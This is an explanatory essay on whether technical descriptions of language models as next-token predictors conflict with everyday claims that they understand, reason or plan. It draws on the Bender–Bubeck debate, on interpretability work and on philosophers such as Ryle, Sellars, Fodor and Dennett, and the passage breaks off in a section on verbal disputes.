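# Do scientific and everyday descriptions of AI systems conflict over understanding, reasoning and planning?

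## Two ways of describing a language model, and four kinds of disagreement

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to converse and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People who use them routinely say that the model understood a question, reasoned its way to an answer or planned a piece of work. Researchers who study the same models describe them as systems that compute probabilities over fragments of words, and some conclude that no understanding took place. Linguists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the second description contradicts the first, and about what kind of disagreement this is.

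### The debate at the Computer History Museum

On 25 March 2025 the Computer History Museum in California held a public debate on whether language models understand or only mimic their training data. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, argued that they do not understand. In 2021 she and her coauthors had introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argued that language models do understand. In a 2023 paper that he led while at Microsoft, he and his coauthors claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model.

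The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) outlines both cases. Bender argued that people understand each other by drawing on context and cues from the speaker as well as the words. A language model, she said, trains only on the form of words, and if a chatbot's output makes sense, that is because the reader makes sense of it. She held to this view in El Español's interview *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (November 2026), where she said that readers imagine a mind behind the text because human writers have one, but that a chatbot has none.

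Bubeck argued more loosely that understanding "is in the eye of the beholder" and comes in degrees. He suggested that people ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand more, and worry less about whether the chatbot itself had understood. In his closing remarks, he acknowledged that the models are both parrot and spark, and that the balance between the two is shifting.

Neither Bender nor Bubeck considered a high score on a standard test sufficient evidence that a language model understands. Bender called the claim that language models understand extraordinary and said it needs extraordinary evidence. She wanted the relevant data made public because a sensible answer may show only how closely a system models its training text, and outsiders cannot tell without inspecting that text. Bubeck would judge a system by interacting with it at length, probing to see how deep it can go.

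Bender had earlier defended a stronger position, which gives little weight to evidence of this kind. Her course slides, the University of Washington's *Neural language models*, include a talk that she and Alexander Koller gave in 2020. They define form as the marks, bytes or movements that make up an utterance, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They define understanding an expression as recovering what the speaker intended to communicate by it in that context. They then argue that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They illustrate this with an octopus that observes the messages passing between two people and learns to imitate one of them. The octopus can manage small talk about sunsets, but it has never had any access to bears or sticks when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a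 stick. Bender and Koller used GPT-2, a 2019 model, to generate the octopus's reply, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears, so the argument now rests on the principle rather than on that reply. If the principle is right, good performance by a system trained on form alone could never show that it understands.

Bubeck's evidence has grown since the debate. In a podcast that The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* summarises, he called mathematics the best test of general ability, because a proof requires long, consistent reasoning and a single mistake ruins it. At the museum he had said that language models might make mathematical breakthroughs. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* reported that OpenAI released 722 research papers with AI-created solutions on one day in October 2026. Someone can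 accept all of those results and still agree with Bender, which is a first sign that the disagreement is not simply about what the models can do.

### How a language model works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. During training, its error on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Suppose the training text is "the kettle is on the stove" and the model has received everything before "stove". If it gave "stove" a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.69. With a probability of 0.01, the error would be about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce this error over an enormous body of text. To generate text, a program picks one token according to the probabilities,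 adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Developers rarely release a model straight after this first stage. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes two common forms of further training. In one, the model trains on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. In the other, human raters compare outputs, and a reward based on their preferences steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Both change the weights that store what the model learned from prediction, rather than just filtering its output. Companies then connect the model to search engines, databases and other software. Lin's example is GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. GeneGPT still worked by predicting one token at a time. "It only predicts the next token"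 therefore accurately describes one operation, but it doesn't settle what a system can do by repeating that operation thousands of times with tools attached.

Many recent models produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, quotes an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who describes such a model as one that "thinks out loud". For each token, the network passes information in one direction through a fixed structure. But the text it has already produced becomes part of its next input, so that text can serve as scratch paper. Newport was writing about a result from May 2026, in which an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Mathematicians located the counterexample in a long transcript of such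 text and rewrote it as a shorter proof.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the standard safeguard of testing a system on data that its developers held back from training. She adds that even a benchmark with a large variety of tasks is a poor stand-in for understanding in general. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, recount an older case of a misleading score. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test that asked which of two statements fitted an argument. Other researchers noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the right choice. When they rebuilt the test to remove this clue, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing.

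Interpretability research looks inside a system, rather than at its scores, and tries to identify what a network's internal states represent and what they cause. While a model processes a sentence, each layer of the network holds long lists of numbers. A researcher can check whether some fact about the sentence, such as which noun is the subject of the verb, can be read from those numbers, and can then alter them to see whether the output changes as expected. Bender's slides cite early work that read information from the numbers in this way and found something analogous to grammatical structure inside BERT. Mitchell and Krakauer asked for new probing methods because, when they wrote, the workings of large models were mostly opaque even to the people who built them.

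### Everyday and scientific descriptions

Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a ten o'clock meeting in Leeds, a two-hour train journey and a twenty-minute walk from the station, and asks for a schedule. The model produces a few lines of arithmetic and then a timetable that starts with the 7.30 train. An everyday description would use ordinary mental words, such as "It understood what I needed, worked out the times and planned my morning." A scientific description of the same event would mention the training that made such a timetable a likely continuation, the internal states that carried the number ten forward, or the share of similar problems on which the model gets the times right.

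"Everyday" refers to a way of explaining, not to who is speaking. Lin makes this point about the word "folk", and observes that people, including researchers, hold informal and technical accounts at the same time. Lin's folk theories include dismissive slogans such as "just autocomplete" as well as talk of minds. The technical literature supports this point. Bender's slides quote the phrase "a model that understands sentence relationships" from the 2019 paper that introduced BERT, where it describes a goal, and "machine comprehension" from another paper that year. Mitchell and Krakauer point to benchmark names, including "general language understanding" and "reading comprehension", which presuppose that a good score requires the named ability. "Chain of thought" is another everyday phrase that has become a technical term.

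Complaints about this habit are old. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, return to a warning that the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave his colleagues in 1976. He argued that a programmer who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to show. McDermott advised naming it "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

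### Four things a disagreement can be

In one kind of disagreement, people give rival answers to the same question, and at most one of them is right. Evidence resolves a disagreement like this, provided that both sides agree beforehand on what would count. For example, two people who disagree about whether the last train leaves at 11.10 or 11.40 can check the timetable. The argument over BERT's test score was also of this kind. The question was whether the score depended on the stray clues, and rebuilding the test settled it.

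Suppose a car stops at a junction. One passenger says it stopped because the brake pads gripped the discs, and another says it stopped because the light was red. Both can be right, because the first describes the mechanism and the second gives the driver's reason. The explanations seem to compete only if we assume that a car can stop for just one reason. We can resolve the apparent conflict by spelling out which question each explanation answers, not by gathering more facts about the brakes. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that many quarrels between scientific and everyday accounts were of this sort.

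A third possibility is that one word has two senses. An American and an Englishman might disagree about whether a flat is on the first floor because the American counts the street level as the first floor and the Englishman counts the storey above it. They can settle the matter by saying how many flights of stairs there are instead. "Understand" could cause the same confusion. Bender and Koller use it to mean recovering a speaker's intention. Lin separates a functional sense, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from a human-like sense that involves a body and experience. Lin holds that current models have a good deal of functional understanding but lack the human-like kind. Someone who says that models understand in the functional sense therefore doesn't contradict someone who says that they don't in the human-like sense.

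Some disagreements remain even when both sides agree on the facts and know how the other uses the word. A dairy farmer and an oat drink manufacturer may agree on exactly what is in a carton and still argue over whether it should be labelled "milk". They disagree about how the word should be used, so analysing the liquid cannot settle the dispute. The answer depends on what the word is for and who would be misled, and the dispute may end in a convention or a law. Bender and Inie's article openly makes this kind of argument. They object to describing these systems with "understand", "reasoning" and "chain of thought" because, they argue, such words invite misplaced trust and hide the people responsible for the output. They want writers to describe what people use a system to do. Bubeck took a similar view on the narrower point about vocabulary. He told the museum's audience that it is "not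 great" to treat chatbots as human, and that the field needs better words.

A single exchange can contain all four kinds of disagreement. Bender claims that a test of text in and text out measures only how well a system models its training data, which experiments can support or undermine. Bubeck changes the question when he suggests asking whether the chatbot helped its user to understand. His "continuum" and her recovery of intentions may be different senses of the word "understand", and both debaters have views on which words people ought to use. Mitchell and Krakauer's open questions are just as mixed. They ask a conceptual question, whether talk of understanding in these systems is a "category error", and an experimental one, whether the models form something like the mental models that people have. They also ask whether it would still make sense to call statistical correlation's solutions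 "shortcuts" if correlation alone came to do everything that human understanding does. That question is about the choice of word, because the facts would already be settled. Language researchers split almost evenly in a 2022 survey over whether a text-only model could understand "in some non-trivial sense", but the survey doesn't show how many of them had the same sense in mind.

### Why "understand", "reason" and "plan" may come apart

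The same diagnosis may not apply to all three verbs. A person who understands train timetables still understands them while asleep, so understanding is not something done at a particular moment. This makes it unclear whether to look for understanding in the Leeds example in how the model would handle a cancelled train, in the structure of its internal states, or in experience that no test can detect. People who agree on every measurement could still disagree about whether the word "understand" applies.

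The ambiguity in "reasoning" is easier to investigate. The word can mean the lines of arithmetic on the screen or the process that led to the 7.30 train, which may or may not have depended on those lines. Experimenters can change or delete the lines and see whether the answer changes. The distinction is clearer in the mathematical results, since a valid proof is valid whatever produced it. Newport attributes the Erdős counterexample to the patient and systematic use of existing techniques, while Bubeck sees such results as a leap from recombining knowledge to making new mathematics. Neither disputes the mathematics, and they may not even disagree about whether the model reasoned.

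The disagreement over "plan" has an even larger factual part. The timetable is a plan, as any such document is, and nobody doubts that the model produced it. Whether the model planned depends on whether some internal state already represented the arrival in Leeds when the model produced the first line, and whether that state helped to set the departure time. Interpretability researchers can look for such a state and interfere with it. If they found one, a critic could accept that the model had planned the morning and still deny that it understood what a meeting is.

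## Ryle's view: the two descriptions answer different questions

Gilbert Ryle, who taught philosophy at Oxford from 1924 to 1968, spent years on disputes in which a scientific account seems to rule out something everyone says in ordinary life. He thought that in many of them the two sides were answering different questions. He died long before modern chatbots existed, but on a view like his, "it understood my question" and "it computed a probability for each next token" can both be true of the chatbot that planned a morning trip to Leeds. In the same way, the brake pads and the red light can both explain why a car stopped.

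### Quarrels that more evidence cannot settle

In *Dilemmas*, Ryle (1954) examines conflicts between answers to different problems, where accepting one answer seems to require rejecting the other. He sets aside disputes between rival solutions to the same problem.

One of Ryle's examples is a physiologist who studies perception by looking at ear-drums and nerve fibres and by reading instruments. His theory seems to imply that people never perceive what is really there. If so, he never saw the nerve fibres either, and he has no evidence for his theory. His conclusion conflicts with something everybody has learned from experience, which Ryle calls a platitude. Ryle denies that this is a conflict between a scientific theory and a common-sense theory, since a child who looks out of the window to see whether it is raining has no theory about eyes.

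Blame is another example. Everyone knows that children who are brought up well tend to behave better as adults, and everyone blames some adults for what they do. But if a man's bad conduct comes from a bad upbringing, the blame seems to pass to his parents, then to his grandparents, and in the end to nobody. Ryle observes that the same person often holds both views, believing in free will on some days of the week and in causal explanations on the others.

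When two theories are rivals, any remaining evidence for one is a reason to look for better evidence for the other, but in the quarrel about blame, each side already has all the support it could want. The claim about upbringing answers questions such as "What difference did his parents' scolding and example make to him?" The claim about blame generalises from answers to questions such as "Was he wrong to do that, or was he having a seizure?" A study of ten thousand families would tell us more about scolding, but not whether this particular man was having a seizure when he hit someone. Ryle therefore thought that such quarrels call for philosophical work on what each claim commits people to, and that more research of the kind that produced the claims would not help.

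Ryle thought that some conflicts between a science and an older way of talking were real disagreements. Theologians who defended Bishop Ussher's date for the creation against Charles Lyell's geology were answering the same question as Lyell, how old the Earth is, and they eventually gave way. Scientists also strayed into theology. Ryle classes T. H. Huxley's picture of man as a chess player facing an invisible opponent as bad theology, with no experiment behind it. People learned where one subject ended and the other began only through long argument. The argument over language models may also include real disagreements, since a user who says that a chatbot understood her may also have beliefs about its machinery that an engineer is entitled to correct.

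### Why the word "category" is no skeleton key

Philosophers often put this point by saying that the two sides use concepts of different categories. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who listed about ten basic questions to ask about a person or thing, such as what sort of thing it is, how heavy it is and where it is. Terms that answer the same question belong to the same category. "158 pounds" is a true or false answer to how much Socrates weighs, but it isn't an answer, even a false one, to where he is.

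Ryle thought Aristotle's ten categories were far too few, and that no fixed list would be enough. He took six terms from bridge: singleton, trump, vulnerable, slam, finesse and revoke. None fits into Aristotle's list, and no two are alternatives to each other, although all six belong to one card game. A player can ask whether a card is a heart or a spade, but asking whether it is a singleton or a trump offers no real choice. A singleton is a player's only card in a suit, and a trump is a card in the suit that beats the others, so one card can be both.

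Ryle concluded that the word "category" can draw attention to a difference but can't resolve every dispute. To show that two people are talking at cross-purposes, one has to show in detail how the concepts they rely on work in reasoning. Someone who says that understanding and computation belong to different categories still has to argue for that conclusion.

### The college auditor

Ryle develops this kind of argument most fully in his fifth lecture, which discusses the apparent clash between physics and everyday experience. The physicist Arthur Eddington had dramatised the clash by contrasting the solid, coloured table he sat at with the scientific table, which is mostly empty space.

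Ryle uses economics as an example. Economists described what people tend to do when they buy and sell and want to come out of it well. When economics was new, a thoughtful person might have worried that this description meant his hospitable brother, who took little interest in money, was really someone who sought only gain. But the description applies to the brother whenever he goes shopping with the aim of coming out of it well. It doesn't imply that he often does so, or that he cares about little else.

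The lecture then describes an undergraduate whose college auditor lets him inspect the accounts. Everything in college life appears in them, the teaching as tuition fees, the football as the groundsman's wages and the dinners as the butcher's bills. The student suggests that the accounts show only one part of college life, as a chimney sweep sees only the chimneys. The auditor replies that the accounts include the payments to the sweep too. He says the accounts cover the whole college, and more objectively than the stories the student tells his brothers and sisters. The student begins to wonder whether his own way of thinking about the college is wrong.

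The accounts "cover" the library only in the sense that they include an entry for every book, with its price and a record that it arrived. Every figure would have been the same if the librarian had bought books on other subjects and in other languages at the same prices, so the accounts contain no claims, true or false, about what is in the books. But the student and the auditor are dealing with the same library. Its books must also be more than their prices, since an object cannot consist merely in costing half a crown. The philosopher Edward Feser, who retells the story in Catholic World Report's *Science, microphysics, and the everyday world* (2023), adds that the accounts record real features of the college, though very abstract ones, and are not a useful fiction.

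Barry Stroud, in his preface to the 2015 edition of Ryle's book, points out that Ryle does not settle conflicts by assigning each side its own domain. One has to show that one side, properly understood, does not deny what we know to be true on the other. Giving money to the auditor and books to the student would not show this. Stroud calls this a high standard and leaves readers to judge whether Ryle meets it. Assigning computation to engineers and understanding to users does not meet it, because both groups are talking about the same reply. A user who learned that a hidden person had typed the reply would rightly change her mind about what the model had understood.

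### Technical terms and what they leave out

A child can recognise the queen of hearts, but only someone who knows some bridge can recognise it as a trump. Looking more closely at the card would not help, yet whether it is a trump is a public fact that players can get wrong. In the sixth lecture, Ryle calls the technical terms of a science "theory-laden" because nobody can grasp them without grasping some of the theory, just as nobody can grasp "trump" without knowing some of the rules of bridge. "Token" and "weight" are laden with the theory of language modelling, but "question" and "understood" are not. Someone who has never heard of a neural network can tell that a chatbot has confused the city of Leeds with the village of Leeds in Kent.

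Formulas that use technical terms leave out a great deal without denying it. Ryle's example is a shipper who reserves space for wine. He counts gallons and ignores where the wine came from. His figures don't imply that it came from nowhere, and the gallons he ships must still be gallons of something. Similarly, the letter *x* in an equation can stand for 7 precisely because it isn't the name of any particular number. The mathematics of next-token prediction does not contain the word "understand", but this is not evidence either way about whether a language model understands anything.

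### The Leeds timetable, step by step

Suppose the user says about her timetable, "It understood my question." She might be answering a friend who wonders whether she had to explain herself twice. Other possible answers are that the model thought she wanted a hotel, or that it sent her to Kent. "It computed a probability for each next token" answers the question of how the program produces text. Other possible answers to that question are that the program retrieves stored replies, or that a person in a call centre types them. "It sent her to Kent" doesn't answer that question, just as "158 pounds" doesn't answer the question of where Socrates is.

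The statement about tokens is also true whatever the model writes. If the model had put her on a train at eleven o'clock, an hour after the meeting began, it would still have computed a probability for each token. So the statement can't help anyone distinguish a reply that shows a grasp of the request from one that doesn't, just as an entry for ten shillings doesn't show whether the college bought a novel or a dictionary. To conclude that the model never grasps anything, even when the timetable is right, a critic would have to add the premise that nothing that works by predicting tokens can understand.

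One problem with the comparison to the auditor is that everybody in the college already knows that the books have contents, just as everybody knows that people see things and sometimes deserve blame. But we can't assume that language models understand, since that is what Bender and Bubeck were debating. An argument like Ryle's can show at most that the everyday description is compatible with the scientific one, not that it is true.

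The comparison also fails because a technical description of a model can settle more than the college's accounts do. The accounts would be the same if the college had bought a dictionary instead of a novel at the same price, but a wrong timetable would contain different tokens from the right one. A complete record of the model's weights and the program that runs it would determine how likely it is to give any particular reply to any question. So saying only that the model predicts tokens leaves open whether it understands, but a detailed description of how it predicts them might settle the question, depending on what we mean when we say that a model understands something.

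### What "it understood" reports

In *Descartes' myth*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacks the natural view that a mental description reports a hidden event. He attributes to Descartes the doctrine that a person has a body that works mechanically and a mind that works by non-mechanical causes, and he calls this a category mistake. A visitor to Oxford makes the same type of mistake if he sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. Ryle accepts that mental processes, such as doing long division, occur. But he denies that they can be added to a list of physical processes as further items of the same sort, just as a flood of tears can't be added to a sedan chair as a second means of transport when someone comes home in both.

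Later in *The Concept of Mind* he argued that many mental words describe dispositions. A glass is brittle if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Knowledge and skill are more complicated because they show in many different ways. When a soldier hits the bull's-eye, observers decide whether it was luck or skill by considering his other shots, how he copes when the wind rises or the target moves, and what advice he gives to his neighbour. They don't look for an extra event inside him before he fired. Place (1999) credits Ryle with showing that most, though not all, ordinary psychological concepts are dispositional. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Julia Tanney rejects many readers' conclusion that Ryle was a behaviourist who wanted to define mental words in terms of behaviour. She argues that he did not think philosophy's job was to supply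 definitions.

"It understood my question" may also resemble "he won the race". The seventh lecture of *Dilemmas* describes a coach who measures a runner's breathing, muscles and nerves, and complains that he cannot find the victory among them. He would not find it among the runner's feelings either, because winning requires having a rival, keeping to the rules and reaching the tape first. Ryle argued that "see" works partly like "win", since someone who has seen a misprint has succeeded in something, and there had to be a misprint to see. A researcher who searches a neural network for the moment of understanding could be repeating the coach's mistake.

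But Ryle also imagines a man who runs onto the track to escape from a bull and reaches the tape before the racers. We hesitate to say that he won, because he wasn't trying to beat anyone. A critic can similarly argue that the model's output is right in the timetable example, but the model doesn't understand. Ryle's account allows this objection, but the critic has to say which condition of understanding the model fails to meet. Pointing out that it predicts tokens doesn't identify one, just as pointing out that a runner moved his legs doesn't give a reason to disqualify him.

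### From "computes" to "just computes"

People often use the word "just" to move from the scientific description to a denial of the everyday one. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this the "just an X" fallacy. Their criticism doesn't depend on their own view that ChatGPT is a complete thinking agent. Their examples from journalists and scholars include "just autocomplete on steroids". The inference is invalid. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A van Gogh is plant pigment in oil, and a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but nobody concludes that the painting has no merit or that the bill has no value.

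Some claims that appear alongside "just" do not depend on the fallacy. Cappelen and Dever quote an essay in which Cal Newport wrote that ChatGPT simply cranks out words one at a time, but also that it has no model of its surroundings and no memory of past conversations. The claim about memory is an ordinary factual one. It is relevant to whether a chatbot could have understood a reference to yesterday's chat, and it can go out of date, since some chatbots now keep notes between conversations.

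A critic can try to repair the inference by adding that token prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody knows how to produce such an explanation, for language models or for human brains. They also accuse the critic of begging the question. The critic must either include understanding questions in "everything the system does", which concedes that the model understands, or exclude it, which assumes the point in dispute.

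A critic need not assume that the model lacks understanding. She can describe what needs explaining in neutral terms, as the production of certain text in response to other text, and then argue that if token prediction explains all of that, we have no reason to suppose that understanding occurs as well. Ryle's account offers a better reply than accusing her of that assumption. Simplicity is a reason to drop a hypothesis when it competes to explain the same thing. But Ryle pointed out that scoring a goal is not a separate process that takes time beyond the kick and the flight of the ball. Physics can explain why the ball crossed the line without mentioning goals, and the team has still scored. The critic's appeal to simplicity therefore works only against people who think of understanding as an additional cause.

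### Whether "the model understands" is itself a category mistake

Other critics use the idea of a category mistake to challenge the everyday description. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker objected to colleagues who write that the brain believes, decides or interprets. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, they hold that such words apply only to human beings and to creatures that behave like them. Someone who says that a brain believes something is therefore describing a part of a creature in terms that make sense only for the whole creature. They call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes.

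Ryle had given a related warning about the saying that our eyes deceive us. The saying treats the eyes as reporters who send false reports. But reporters are themselves good or bad observers, so we would still have to explain how they make mistakes.

The charge of a category mistake differs from the complaint that a model "just" predicts tokens. People who make that complaint usually mean that "the model understands" is false. A category mistake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Ryle's use of the term, produces a sentence that is neither true nor false, because it combines expressions that don't fit together. If "the model understands" were a category mistake, "the model does not understand" would be one too, just as "the number seven is not asleep" is as odd as "the number seven is asleep". Bender argues that it is true that language models do not understand, so she is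 not making the charge that Bennett and Hacker would make.

Their argument does apply to some reports about the parts of a network. A researcher who writes that one layer "believes" the subject of a sentence is plural ascribes belief to a component, when belief makes sense, if at all, only for the whole system. With a chatbot, it is less obvious what the whole is. It could be the file of weights, a single run of the program, one conversation, or the commercial product with its search engine. The choice can affect whether a description is true. If the product looked up the train times, "it knew the times" is true of the product and perhaps false of the weights.

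The point about parts doesn't establish the broader claim that only living creatures can understand, because a user who says "it understood my question" is talking about the whole chatbot. She can also say what would count against her claim, such as a reply giving directions to Kent, so it is unlike standard examples of nonsense. Bennett and Hacker could answer that chatbots resemble people only in conversation, and that the user has given "understood" new conditions of use without saying so. They would then be saying that the word has acquired another sense, which is different from saying that she has made a category mistake.

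### Sellars and the claim to completeness

The story of the auditor works because nobody believes that accounts contain the whole truth about a college. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars took more seriously the idea that science could describe the world completely. His 1962 essay *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* contrasts two "images" of people in the world. The manifest image is a refined version of the framework in which people first came to think of themselves as people. It can include careful observation and statistics, but not explanations that postulate things nobody can perceive. Those explanations make up the scientific image. Each image is supposed to be complete, so a philosopher can't leave them side by side and has to fuse them into one view, as a stereoscope fuses two pictures of a landscape. Elsewhere, Sellars wrote that "science is the measure of all things"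 when it comes to describing and explaining the world.

On this view, the undergraduate has reason to worry. If the complete account of the world includes a language model's arithmetic and nothing that amounts to understanding, then the model does not understand. But saying that the model "just" does arithmetic assumes, without argument, that the arithmetical account is complete.

Sellars did not think that science removes thought from the world. deVries (2012), in *Ontology and the Completeness of Sellars's Two Images*, quotes his argument that we conceive of thoughts in terms of the roles they play, so nothing in principle prevents us from identifying thinking with brain processes. Sellars thought sensations posed a harder problem. By the same reasoning about roles, an account of a language model might leave out the word "understand" and still describe everything that understanding consists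 in. Whether it does depends on the details of the account, not only on whether the account is complete.

deVries also doubts that the scientific image is complete by Sellars's own standard. Sellars held that to call something knowledge is to place it among reasons and justifications, which is more than describing it. He therefore wanted to join the language of people's intentions to that of science. He treated truth as a matter of norms too, so scientists cannot dispense with norms while claiming that their theories are true.

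A small version of this problem arises with language models. If the training text contains a false sentence and the model predicts it confidently, its training error on that sentence is low. But when a researcher reports that the model got 80 per cent of its timetables right, "right" means that they matched the actual trains and what the travellers wanted. So even a test score, which looks like a purely scientific description, depends on a standard that prediction error does not provide.

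The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggests in *The Manifest Image and the Scientific Image* that talk of rival world-pictures may itself be metaphysics "full of false contrasts". If he is right, Sellars's objection lacks the two complete pictures it needs. But a more modest version of Sellars's objection doesn't need them, because two explanations of the same behaviour can compete even if neither explains everything.

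### Fodor and the causes of understanding

Jerry Fodor, who defended a computational theory of the mind, raised a worry of this modest kind. Psychologists ask what happens inside people that enables them to understand sentences, and they expect a causal answer. Ryle seemed to be telling them that they had mistaken a question about concepts for one about mechanisms. Fodor admitted in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that if this was a mistake, "I am in trouble", as Julia Tanney reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*.

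Fodor answered that both questions are legitimate. He borrowed an advertising slogan that called Wheaties, a cereal, the breakfast of champions. We could say Wheaties is the breakfast of champions because champions eat it, which explains what the phrase means. We could also say its vitamins make people strong, which would be a causal explanation. Explaining the meaning does not rule out a causal explanation. Likewise, a clown's fall may count as clever because he falls on purpose, at the right moment and to amuse an audience, but a psychologist can still ask what in his nervous system enables him to do it.

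Ryle argued against one such causal story, that people act intelligently only by first consulting a rule in their heads. People can consult a rule intelligently or stupidly, so to do it intelligently they would first have to consult another rule, and so on without end. Fodor replied that the regress stops if a complicated task breaks down into steps so elementary that the nervous system performs them without consulting anything. Computers show that this is possible. No single multiplication inside a language model requires the model to understand multiplication. Philosophers have not settled the matter, however, and Tanney has argued that Fodor's replies to Ryle do not succeed, as she mentions in her notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

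Fodor's distinction shows why a careless reading of Ryle would be wrong to dismiss interpretability research. A researcher who looks for the internal states that let a model work back from a ten o'clock meeting to a 7.30 train is asking a good question. But Fodor also held that words such as "believe" refer to internal states that cause what people do. If everyday speakers use "understood" in the same way, their claim implies that the model has the right kind of internal state, and an experimenter could discover that it doesn't. Ryle would deny that everyday speakers commit themselves to anything about inner causes. He and Fodor therefore disagree about whether interpretability research could ever refute an everyday claim, even though both can accept that the claim and the mechanism are different topics.

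### Dennett's stances

Daniel Dennett, who studied under Ryle at Oxford, made the idea of different questions more practical by distinguishing three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it was designed to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. In one of Dennett's examples, a chess computer's opponent can predict many of its moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, while tracing its circuits would take far too long to help.

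Dennett kept Ryle's idea that mental words do not name ghostly extra causes. He departed from Ryle by treating everyday mental talk as a predictive strategy, the intentional stance, which can fail. The user who says that the model understood about her journey is in effect predicting how it will respond. If she writes that the operator has cancelled the 7.30, she expects the departure time to change and the walk from the station to stay at twenty minutes. If the model returns the old timetable, her prediction was wrong. This removes the suspicion, which Ryle's approach invites, that the everyday description avoids conflict with science only because nothing could count against it.

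Dennett was also more willing than Bennett and Hacker to apply psychological terms to parts of a person. When he debated them in 2005, he defended scientists who ascribe a reduced form of believing or deciding to parts of the brain, provided that each part does less than the whole person does. A drawback of his view is that the intentional stance also works, to some extent, on a thermostat. Dennett accepted this and regarded the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree. A critic may reply that a description that fits a thermostat is not worth arguing over, and that it would also fit a vast look-up table of stored replies. Good predictions justify saying "it understood" only if the speaker means no more by it than Dennett did.

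### The implication test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a feature of Ryle's method that can serve as a test. He wrote of the "implication threads" of an expression, meaning what it contributes to a statement's consequences, to the ways of checking the statement and to its compatibility with other statements. He gave the example of a weary sailor in a storm who toils voluntarily but reluctantly. Both words can be true of him, although they seem to conflict, because "voluntarily" implies that nobody forced him and "reluctantly" implies that he would rather have been doing something else.

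One can treat the everyday and scientific descriptions of a language model in the same way, by working out what must be the case for each to be true. If neither description implies anything that the other denies, both can be true, and evidence for one is not by itself evidence against the other. If one does, that implication is the thing to investigate. Sometimes the two conflict only when someone adds a premise, and that premise then needs its own defence.

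| Everyday description | Scientific description | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| "It understood my question." | It computed a probability for each next token. | Not unless one adds that nothing which predicts tokens can understand. |
| "It understood that I have to catch a train." | It returns the same timetable when the user writes that the operator has cancelled the train. | Yes, if the claim implies that it can adjust the plan. The user can check by trying several such changes. |
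| "It remembered what I told it yesterday." | It receives no text or stored information from earlier conversations. | Yes. An engineer can inspect what the program passes to the model. |
| "It worked out the departure from the time of the meeting." | Altering its internal record of the meeting time does not change the departure. | Probably, though the model might hold the same information in another place. |
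| "It understood how anxious I was." | It has no feelings. | Only if nobody can understand anxiety without being able to feel it. |

It is hard to find out what the everyday description implies. Ryle noted that the concepts of ordinary life have no manual like the one for bridge, so we have to gather their rules from how people use them. One can ask the speaker whether she would withdraw "it understood my question" if she learned that the model had no internal record of the meeting time. She might withdraw it, or she might say she had only meant that the timetable was what she wanted. Two users may answer differently, and the test will then give different results for the same words.

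Bender and Koller's octopus example shows how an added premise can make the two descriptions conflict. "It trained only on the form of language" does not contradict "it understood my question" as the user meant it. But if someone uses "understood" in Bender and Koller's sense, and accepts their premise that a system cannot learn to understand from form alone, the two descriptions really do conflict. Ryle's argument gives no reason to think this person has merely confused two questions.

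## The view that the disputants use "understand" in different senses

Bender and Koller use "understand" to mean recovering what a speaker intended. A user who says a chatbot understood her may mean only that its reply took account of everything she asked for. Her disagreement with them may disappear once somebody points out that they are using the word differently.

If people who say "language models understand" and people who say "language models don't understand" mean different things by "understand", we can give each sense its own word, and the two sides may then agree on every fact about the models. This diagnosis differs from Ryle's. His undergraduate and auditor both use "library" in the ordinary sense, and the undergraduate's mistake is to treat a list of prices as a rival to an account of what the books contain. The two claims about language models, at least as worded, answer the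 same question, and one is the negation of the other.

### What makes a dispute merely verbal

An American and an Englishman who disagree about which floor a flat is on are having a merely verbal dispute. The philosopher Knoll reports wide agreement on two conditions for such disputes: the parties have no relevant disagreement about the subject, and they use at least one key expression differently.

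The philosopher David Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* (2011) with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. Has the man gone round the squirrel? He has if "going round" means passing to the north of it, then the east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, one side, its back and the other side, because the squirrel faces him throughout.

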